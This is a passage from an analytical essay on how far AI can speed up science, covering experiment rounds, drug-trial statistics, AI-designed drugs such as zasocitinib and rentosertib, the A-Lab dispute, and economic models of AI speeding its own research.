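Finally, Amodei thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. That holds if each one needs only dishes of cells, but pursuing a hundred ideas for new microscopes at once would take a hundred workshops.

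Amodei is open to progress faster than tenfold, even 1,000 years' worth in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical about getting 100 years' worth in one. Animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time, and he thinks some number of repetitions is "irreducible". A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that nobody can be confident the bottlenecks he describes can't be sped up or avoided. That is true, but a way around them would speed up progress in the next ten years only if somebody found it, built it and persuaded others to trust it in that time.

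Ways around these limits are also slow to develop. Before cells can replace animals in a safety test, scientists have to show that the cell test gives the right answers by comparing its results with those from animals and people. So the first laboratories to use a quicker method have to wait for the slower one. Amodei seems right that the limits would be heavy at first and loosen later, but he offers little evidence on how soon.

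Discoveries may also have less effect outside science than Amodei expects. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites research covering four decades in which American businesses kept getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, while growth slowed for other reasons. Amodei thinks medicine is an exception, because doctors generally use a new drug once it exists.

### How many experiments does an answer need?

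The time a project takes can be written as

time = number of rounds × (thinking time + waiting time)

where a round is one experiment and the planning that leads to the next. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds, each with two weeks of analysis and planning and six weeks of growing cells.

| Change | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 20 | 6 | 120 |
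| Better choices halve the rounds | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 60 |

Computers mostly helped laboratories by speeding up calculation, which removes part of the thinking time. Choosing experiments better removes whole rounds, including the six weeks of waiting in each, so an AI system could save time even though the cells grow no faster.

Choosing experiments well can save a lot of time. Suppose a result has 1,000 possible explanations, exactly one of which is right, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no answer. A laboratory that tests one explanation at a time will need about 500 months on average, or 42 years. If it can find experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, it will need ten months.

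Ten experiments is also the minimum, even for a perfect reasoner, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible patterns, too few to tell 1,000 explanations apart. Amodei's "irreducible" number of repetitions is therefore exactly ten in this case. If the laboratory could design all ten experiments in advance, it could still save time by running them in the same month. It can't do that if each design depends on the previous result, which is what Amodei calls serial dependence.

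Real experiments give noisy results, so biologists repeat them. There may be no experiment that splits the explanations in half, and the right explanation may be missing from the list. But the example shows why choosing experiments well matters so much when each one is slow.

Biology also accounts for only part of the waiting time. At Ginkgo, each of GPT-5's reactions took about 20 hours, but the six rounds took six months. Most of that time was not spent on the reactions, so better organisation and more automation could have shortened it.

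### A drug programme with numbers

Drug development shows the same difference on a larger scale. Suppose each of a company's drug programmes takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and review, and one programme in ten produces an approved drug. If AI made discovery instant, each programme would take eight years, and the company would finish them 1.5 times as fast. If AI instead helped the company choose better drugs, so that one programme in five succeeded, each would still take 12 years, but the company would need only five programmes per approved drug instead of ten.

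A company that always had ten programmes running would get these results.

| | Years per programme | Success rate | Approved drugs in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 | 10% | 8 |
| Instant discovery | 8 | 10% | 12.5 |
| Better choice | 12 | 20% | 17 |
| Both | 8 | 20% | 25 |

The second row assumes that the company can run more trials at once because its programmes no longer spend time in discovery. If a shortage of patients and hospitals already limits the number of trials, instant discovery adds no approved drugs, because the new candidates have to wait for a trial. Better choice of candidates still doubles the number of approved drugs.

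Somebody who already has the disease, however, must still wait at least 12 years for a new drug. Better choice doesn't shorten that wait, but it makes a drug more likely to arrive at the end of it. If five companies run independent programmes side by side, better choice raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 41 to 67 per cent.

The published figures are close to these round numbers. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* says that the whole process takes 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part, and that 7.9 per cent of drugs entering phase 1 reach approval. On those figures, instant discovery would make a programme about 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast, and companies start trials of about 13 drugs for each one approved. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, phase 2 trials whether it seems to work in patients, and phase 3 trials whether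 the effect holds up in a larger group. The figures are worse for cancer drugs, for which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and a success rate below 5 per cent, or more than 20 drugs per approval.

Most failed drugs drop out before the eight years are up, so doubling the success rate would save less than half of the time and money, though the savings would still be large. ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, mostly for trials and the failures within them, and notes that AI has so far made almost no difference to that part. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites a more recent average of $879 million. Whichever figure is right, the importance of failures is a reason to expect a great deal from AI if it can improve the choice of which drugs to test, but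 little from faster discovery.

### Why a better test can beat a bigger screen

Drug companies have already tried speeding up discovery. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that chemists in the 1980s and 1990s became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell tenfold. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per approved drug doubled about every nine years, rising nearly a hundredfold.

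Scannell and Bosley use a model of choosing drug candidates to explain how this could happen. Each candidate has a true score, which is how well it would do in patients, and a test score, which is how well it does in cells, in animals or on a computer. A company sees only the test score, so it takes the highest scorers forward and finds out later whether they work.

*Predictive validity* is how well the test ranks the candidates in order of their true scores. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and 0 if the test is useless. They assume the test scores and true scores both follow a bell curve.

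Suppose one candidate in 100 is truly good enough to become a drug, and the company picks the one with the highest test score. Under their assumptions, the chance that it picked a good one is roughly as follows.

| Predictive validity, ρ | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 49% | 65% |

A gain of 0.1 in predictive validity helps about as much as a tenfold increase in the number of candidates. Scannell and Bosley find that over much of the range it helps more, though they suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise. If a test is very poor, screening more candidates hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 1,000 candidates to 100,000 raises the chance of picking a good one only from about 2 to 3 per cent.

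Adding more tests doesn't easily make up for poor ones. In another of their examples, the best tenth of candidates count as good and each test passes the top tenth. With one test at a correlation of 0.9, a company must screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three tests at 0.6, it must screen 70, and a larger share of those it selects are bad.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity has fallen over the decades because good tests fall out of use. A test that predicts well soon leads to good treatments, and then nobody has much reason to study that disease, so researchers are left with the diseases for which they have poor tests. This hypothesis is hard to confirm because companies rarely learn how the candidates they rejected would have done in patients. Approval standards have also risen, which makes the same tests look worse.

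On this account, AI might help drug discovery a lot or hardly at all. A system that generates a million new molecules moves a company to the right in the table, as earlier machines did, while one that better predicts what a drug will do in people moves it down. But most of the available data come from tests on cells and animals, and a model that perfectly predicts the results of mouse tests is no better at predicting a drug's effects in patients than the tests themselves.

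A model trained on the results of an existing test could make a company's choices worse. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can have this effect if that test agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients, and such a model is likely to do both. Its agreement with the first test looks like confirmation but adds no new information about people.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

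The best-known figures on AI-discovered drugs come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which followed drugs from companies founded around AI.

| | AI-discovered drugs | Historical average |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% succeed | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | About 40% succeed | About 40% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 results depend mostly on the molecule's properties, such as whether it is safe and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 results depend on whether acting on the chosen target helps against the disease. So AI seems to have become good at designing molecules but no better than people at choosing their targets.

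That reading fits Scannell and Bosley's model, but the evidence is thin. *Redefining drug discovery* bases the phase 1 rate on 21 successes in 24 drugs. If those 24 were a fair sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 97 per cent, still above the historical range. The phase 2 sample was smaller. Four successes in ten, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from 12 to 74 per cent, so AI could be much better or much worse than people at choosing targets without these figures showing it.

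The drugs were not a fair sample either. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most of these programmes used well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Computer-aided drug discovery* notes that AI projects cluster around cancer and a family of proteins called kinases because plenty of data exist for both. It warns against treating the list of drugs in trials as evidence that AI improves success rates.

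If the phase 1 gain is real, and AI raises the success rate there from 50 to 85 per cent with everything else unchanged, companies would need to start trials of seven or eight drugs for each approval, down from 13. But about six would still have to go into phase 2, because the extra drugs that pass phase 1 are no more likely to work. Almost all the saving would be in phase 1 trials, which are the smallest.

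We can learn little from individual failures of AI-designed drugs, since more than nine in ten ordinary drugs fail too. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, an AI-designed drug that its developers dropped after phase 1 although it seemed safe. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work. Exscientia's case shows that choosing a molecule well may not help if the target is poor.

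#### A better drug for a known target

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the furthest along of the drugs that people describe as AI-designed. In two phase 3 trials, 61 and 52 per cent of patients improved by at least 90 per cent after 16 weeks, compared with 5 and 4 per cent on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a later direct comparison, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in over 35 per cent of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate of Sotyktu, an approved drug.

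Sotyktu acts on the same protein, TYK2, so zasocitinib shows that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target. Much of the computing was simulation. Nimbus, which developed the drug, worked with Schrödinger, whose software calculates from physics how tightly a molecule will bind. Calling zasocitinib "AI-designed" therefore overstates AI's role, since older kinds of scientific computing also contributed.

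#### Rentosertib and a new target

Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose targets. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and then to design rentosertib to block it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* calls TNIK a well-characterised target, while the leader of the phase 3 trial says nobody had linked it to fibrosis before. Both can be true, because biologists can know a protein's structure well without knowing that it matters in a particular disease.

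Discovery was quick, taking about 18 months from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *AI Meets IPF*, by Insilico's researchers, gives the company's average time from starting a project to choosing a candidate as 13 months, against 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. If those figures are comparable, Insilico saves between about one and a half and three years, which would speed up a whole drug programme of 10 to 15 years by 10 to 40 per cent.

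The phase 2a trial gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Doctors measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a full breath, an amount that falls as the disease gets worse. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that it rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo.

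That is encouraging but not conclusive. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, the ranges of uncertainty were wide, from 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. By a rough calculation from those ranges, the difference between the groups was about 119 millilitres, with a range of uncertainty that just includes zero. The result also comes from the dose that looked best of the three tested, and the trial's findings on quality of life were "largely inconclusive".

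Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, which will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year each. The trial's lead investigator expects this phase and approval to take three to four years if all goes well, at least twice as long as the company spent on discovery. If rentosertib works, it will be good evidence that AI can choose a new drug target successfully, though one success would not show how often AI does so.

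### How short can a trial be?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug lengthens life by a few months and has serious side effects, so doctors need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. For a drug that clearly works, he thinks the whole process could take about a year. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were approved in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

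Statistics support part of this. To have a good chance of detecting an effect, a simple trial needs about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each group, where δ is the average effect of the drug and σ is how much patients vary. If the effect is a fifth of the usual variation, the trial needs 400 patients per group. If it is half of the variation, 64 are enough. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter.

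Choosing the right patients helps for the same reason. Suppose a drug works only in the one in five patients with a particular mutation. In a trial of all patients, the average effect is a fifth as large, so the trial needs about 25 times as many people as one that recruits only those with the mutation. A system that could identify those patients in advance would save a lot of time wherever patients are hard to find.

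A large effect does not shorten every part of a trial. Fibrosis patients in the rentosertib trial have to take the drug for a year because the trial measures decline over a year. And however well a drug works, doctors have to treat about 3,000 patients without seeing a serious side effect to be fairly sure that it strikes fewer than one in 1,000. COVID-19 vaccines were an unusually favourable case because the infection was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough cases to compare.

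Zasocitinib shows how long approval can take in ordinary times for a drug with a large effect. Its maker, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug's two main phase 3 trials had succeeded. Takeda says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has now accepted its application for priority review and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. That will be more than a year after the results, and much of that time passed before the FDA accepted the application. AI could help with the paperwork, but a year for the whole process looks very optimistic for most drugs.

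Drugs against ageing are the extreme case, since it would take decades to see whether people lived longer. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would give an answer sooner. Insilico says that rentosertib reduced patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, which estimate age from measurements of the body. Scannell and Bosley's warning applies here, because six clocks can agree and still predict lifespan poorly. Researchers would have to follow people for years to find out.

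### AlphaFold and the heavy atoms

AlphaFold has helped crystallographers get round a bottleneck. Kendrew's group needed heavy atoms to recover the phases of its X-ray waves, and finding suitable ones was slow. Crystallographers can now often calculate phases from a structure that AlphaFold predicts and use them as a starting point for interpreting the real measurements. They still have to grow the crystal and put it in the X-ray beam, but many can skip the search for heavy atoms. Crystallographers had borrowed phases from similar structures for decades, and AlphaFold made the method work for many proteins for which no sufficiently similar structure was known.

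AlphaFold2's effect on later research is harder to measure. DeepMind reports that the Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies how to support innovation, found that researchers who used the program submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. The program may not have caused the whole difference, because more productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner, as happened with computers. But the figure makes it unlikely that prediction has simply replaced experiment, and biologists seem to have used the predictions to do more experiments.

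Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data. They found that many predictions matched well, but some parts were wrong even where the program's confidence score was very high. They recommended treating a prediction as a hypothesis, which can speed up an experiment but can't replace it if the details matter.

Amodei fairly calls AlphaFold a proof of principle from a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Chemists can know a protein's shape without knowing whether blocking that protein will help a patient, and many drugs fail in phase 2 trials.

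### A-Lab and the 41 materials

Automated laboratories that choose their own next experiment, often called self-driving laboratories, should in principle cut both the number of rounds and the time between them. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became the most famous in 2023. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in a furnace and measured the products with X-rays. Software chose the recipes, partly by learning from published ones, and changed them when they did not produce the intended material. The team reported in *Nature* that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new materials that computers had predicted.

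Chemists including Robert Palgrave at University College London and Leslie Schoop at Princeton concluded from the X-ray data that A-Lab had not made any new materials. Many of the predicted materials contain two similar metals, each in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a real sample, the two metals often mix at random across those positions. The mixed versions can give almost the same X-ray patterns as the orderly ones, and chemists had already made many of them. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this mixed kind.

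Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns more carefully, but defended A-Lab as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory can do. He has a point about the robots, which sped up the work by making dozens of samples in less than three weeks with little help.

But the main claim was that the materials were new, and the critics seem to be right to dispute it. A-Lab's automated analysis, a test in Scannell and Bosley's sense, could not reliably tell a new material from a known one. In a laboratory with that fault, later experiments also suffer, because the software is more likely to repeat methods it has wrongly recorded as successful. GPT-5's work at Ginkgo avoided this problem mainly because the brightness of a fluorescent protein is easy to measure.

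### When a model can replace an experiment

A simulation can replace an experiment if scientists know the equations, can solve them accurately enough, and have checked them on similar cases. Engineers can therefore test many aircraft wings on a computer and build only a few. Calculations of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein are less certain but good enough to help chemists decide which molecules to make. Simulation works badly for a whole patient because nobody can write down equations for everything that happens in the body.

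A learned model doesn't need the equations, but it needs many examples that resemble the new case. AlphaFold had well over 100,000 known protein structures to learn from, which crystallographers and others had deposited in a shared database, in a standard form, over half a century. Each structure was a fairly reliable answer to the same question of what shape a given protein takes.

Most of biology has nothing like that. Amodei says the problem is less a shortage of data than a shortage of clear data that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell. Published findings are also unreliable. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories can't reproduce 75 to 90 per cent of the preclinical results in prominent journals. A model trained on those papers will learn many of their mistakes.

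The shortage is worst for results in people. The FDA approves only around 50 new drugs a year, and companies don't publish everything they learn from the failures. Those drugs also cover hundreds of diseases, so for any one disease a model may have only a handful of examples. AI might learn more from these examples by combining them with genetic data and patients' medical records, but it is hard to say how much more.

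When there are too few examples, an AI system can help most by choosing which ones to collect. A laboratory might run an experiment because it would most improve the model, even if another experiment looked more likely to produce a drug. This slows the work at first but saves time later if the model makes further experiments unnecessary. Choosing experiments this way is also one of the few ways round Amodei's limits that people can start on now, with existing AI.

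*Rewiring Drug Research and Development* cites an analysis which found that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials in people. It says that for stroke, despite massive investment, there is no evidence that animal results carry over to patients. Training a model on more of the same animal experiments would not fix that. The model would need results from people who have had strokes, and many of those results would have to come from new trials, which could take a long time.

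## Whether AI speeds its own improvement more than computers did

An experiment in AI research usually means training a model on a set of chips and measuring how well it does. This requires no mice or patients, so an AI agent can write the code, start the run and read the results. If the work produces a better model, that model can do the next round of research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

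On this argument, computing is a poor guide to AI, because people did the research that improved computers, while AI could do much of the research that improves AI.

### Computers that helped to design computers

Computers also helped to improve computers, because each generation of chips ran the software that helped to design the next. Engineers drew the circuits of the first microprocessors by hand. Today's chips can have tens of billions of transistors, and engineers need software to place them, connect them and simulate the result before manufacturing.

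Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the same finding as a fall in research productivity of about 6.8 per cent a year.

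Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* replies that this is unsurprising, because density had already doubled about 25 times, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first. That is a fair objection to the word "harder", but the industry still needed the extra people.

An 18-fold rise over 25 doublings means that each doubling needed about 12 per cent more researchers than the one before. Those researchers already had design software, so the 12 per cent increase was needed even with computers' help. If every doubling had made chip designers another 12 per cent more productive, the companies could have kept to Moore's law with the staff they had in the early 1970s.

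### When the machine supplies the labour

Design software mostly did calculations that engineers specified. Engineers still decided what to build and which problems to work on, and companies had to recruit and train more of them when the work grew. An AI agent that does research adds to the workforce, and a company can start another copy as soon as it has the chips to run it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that all these workers will keep getting more capable.

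The chip industry took more than 40 years to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company had about 5,300 employees. An agent can't do as much as a researcher, but even if 20 agents did the work of one person, 30,000 would add the equivalent of 1,500 people.

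### When feedback becomes acceleration

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to AI that improves itself without human help. In the loosest sense, computers have been improving themselves for decades. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask about something more specific, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. It means that AI progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers, chips or other outside resources. In simple terms, it requires

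f > d

where f is the percentage by which one gain in capability raises research output, and d is the percentage by which the next gain is harder than the last. For chips, f fell short of d, and extra people made up the difference.

Suppose each gain is 15 per cent harder than the last, the first takes ten weeks, and the company adds no staff or chips.

| f | Time for the tenth gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|
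| 0% | 35 weeks | Slows sharply |
| 9% | 16 weeks | Slows gently |
| 15% | 10 weeks | Steady |
| 25% | 5 weeks | Speeds up |

Feedback below the threshold still helps. At 9 per cent, progress doesn't accelerate, but the tenth gain arrives in less than half the time it would take without feedback.

A company that doubled its research output by other means would halve all the times in the table, but a slowing trend would still slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with its own model, in which progress can be rapid without feeding itself and can begin to feed itself before anyone sees it speed up. Recent speed is therefore weak evidence of whether AI has crossed the threshold. In the same model, improvements that companies share can take the whole industry past the threshold even when no company would cross it alone.

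Acceleration can also stop. If the code that runs a model already reaches half the maximum speed its chips allow, agents can at most double that speed. Further progress then depends on parts of the work where agents may help less.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues estimate f and d with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score.

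The estimate of d is based on *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort behind it. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Keeping up that pace has therefore taken about three times as much effort for each seven points as for the previous seven, or roughly 15 per cent more for each successive point.

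To estimate f, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Studies from early 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, had found no clear benefit from AI. Anthropic's models have gained 16 points since then, so a fourfold improvement works out to about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

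Both estimates could easily be wrong. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and because research needs more than labour. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put f at 2 to 4 per cent. An f of 15 per cent would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

But d could also be too high. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of training is counted. With the other numbers unchanged, d falls to between 7 and 8 per cent, which is below 9. But research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise d. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

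The 9 per cent is also an average, so the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. Two of the economists say in their METR note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and the estimates are too loose for anyone to do so.

### Waiting for chips

AI research also has slow experiments, because ideas must be tested on models and agents can think of tests faster than a company can find chips to run them. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on the final training of models and the rest on experiments.

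OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) hints that experiments at the company are waiting for chips. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. The following week, the chips allocated to one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59 per cent, and work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips.

If agents multiply research labour while the number of chips stays fixed, the benefit depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. Putting that share into Benjamin Jones's formula, where a low θ means strong bottlenecks, gives these increases in research output.

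| θ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 times | 126 times |
| 0 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| −1 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

In the last row, unlimited researchers would never raise output by more than half.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far AI companies can substitute between researchers and chips, using changes in their relative prices. If companies switch readily to whichever gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. In a joint paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call these findings "inconclusive", so any row of the table could be the right one.

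Nobody is sure whether larger models need larger experiments. If small tests show how an idea will work in a large model, good researchers can make a lot of progress with a few chips. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models, at about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas would therefore look mediocre in a small test, which is the problem Scannell and Bosley described in drug screening.

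Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found ideas that suit large models because their supply of chips kept growing. A company with a fixed supply would have more reason to look for ideas that work on small models, as university researchers already do.

METR has tested how well AI agents can speed up the training of a small language model, where experiments are cheap. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train such a model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. Each further 1 per cent gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, and they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR had six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000. The models found some improvements cheaply, but the gains levelled off after they had spent a few thousand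 dollars.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples it can reach and leaves the rest to people. METR's published curve comes from a single run, and a better model should find more improvements. Still, the agents stopped finding improvements before they had spent their budget, so chips were not their only constraint.

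Agents also need chips to run, and a chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, overtook its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares.

Better models bring in revenue that buys more chips, which can relieve the shortage. Chip companies presumably paid for their extra researchers in much the same way. The world's AI computing capacity already grows about 3.3-fold a year, but this loop is slower than the one through software because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

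### What the companies measure

The AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Work that Claude mostly completes from a broad instruction while a person supervises |
| Anthropic's code that Claude wrote | Over 90% of contributions in September | Undefined: a contribution could be one line or a whole set of changes |
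| Anthropic's code per engineer | More than 45 times the 2024 daily average in July to September | Volume, whether or not the code was useful |
| OpenAI's agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 in mid-August | Time that agents spent running |

The first figure comes closest to Benjamin Jones's task share, and it rose much faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's record of automation since 1950. But people still supervise the work Claude leads, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the index depends partly on how accurately Claude assesses its own work.

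The code figures come from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that outsiders have not verified them and that a company that sells a coding agent benefits from saying how much the agent does.

Even if every figure is accurate, more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Strong bottlenecks could explain why writing 45 times as much code did not double the pace, though some of the code may have been worth little.

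The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company called a textbook case of Amdahl's law. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents there spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people. Setting up and supervising agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Hall's warning that new tools create new human work seems to apply to AI companies too.

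In September OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, high-level planning made up a minimal share. OpenAI says its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but they also have far more chips than in 2025, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

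Some evidence suggests that machines are catching up on judgement. In a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. If that lead carries over to whole projects, people will have less reason to do the planning themselves. Kirgis and colleagues' agents abandoned good ideas after one weak result, however, which suggests that the lead doesn't carry over easily.

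Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), published in November, reports Anthropic's latest statement, an amended version of the filing that is more cautious about the future. In it, Anthropic says it could soon reach the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It bases this on forecasts for future models, not on the performance of current ones. Its measurements are also delayed, so a large acceleration could happen before the company detects it.

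Outsiders can't easily test such forecasts. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. METR thought the staff survey offered little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also said the report left out how much research might speed up before AI could do all of it.

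### What other sciences would gain

Suppose the feedback does cross the threshold, and a model that people expected in 2032 arrives in 2028. Mathematicians could use it on open problems the same day. A drug company would also get it four years early and might choose a better drug with it, but that drug would still need years of trials, because getting the model sooner doesn't make the experiments any shorter.

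The early gains may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. They expect acceleration first in fields where a machine can quickly test its own answers, such as software and mathematics, perhaps with breakthroughs in computational chemistry. They expect messier subjects to lag. A model could therefore become very good at making AI cheaper to train without getting much better at working out why a drug fails in patients.

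Discoveries in most sciences also do not improve AI. A better model may help a biologist understand yeast, but her discovery does not improve the next model, so each advance in biology still needs its own experiments.

The narrow gains could spread to other subjects. An AI system used to make training cheaper might find a way to learn from far fewer examples. That would help most in subjects such as stroke research, where good patient data are scarce, although doctors would still have to collect the few examples needed.
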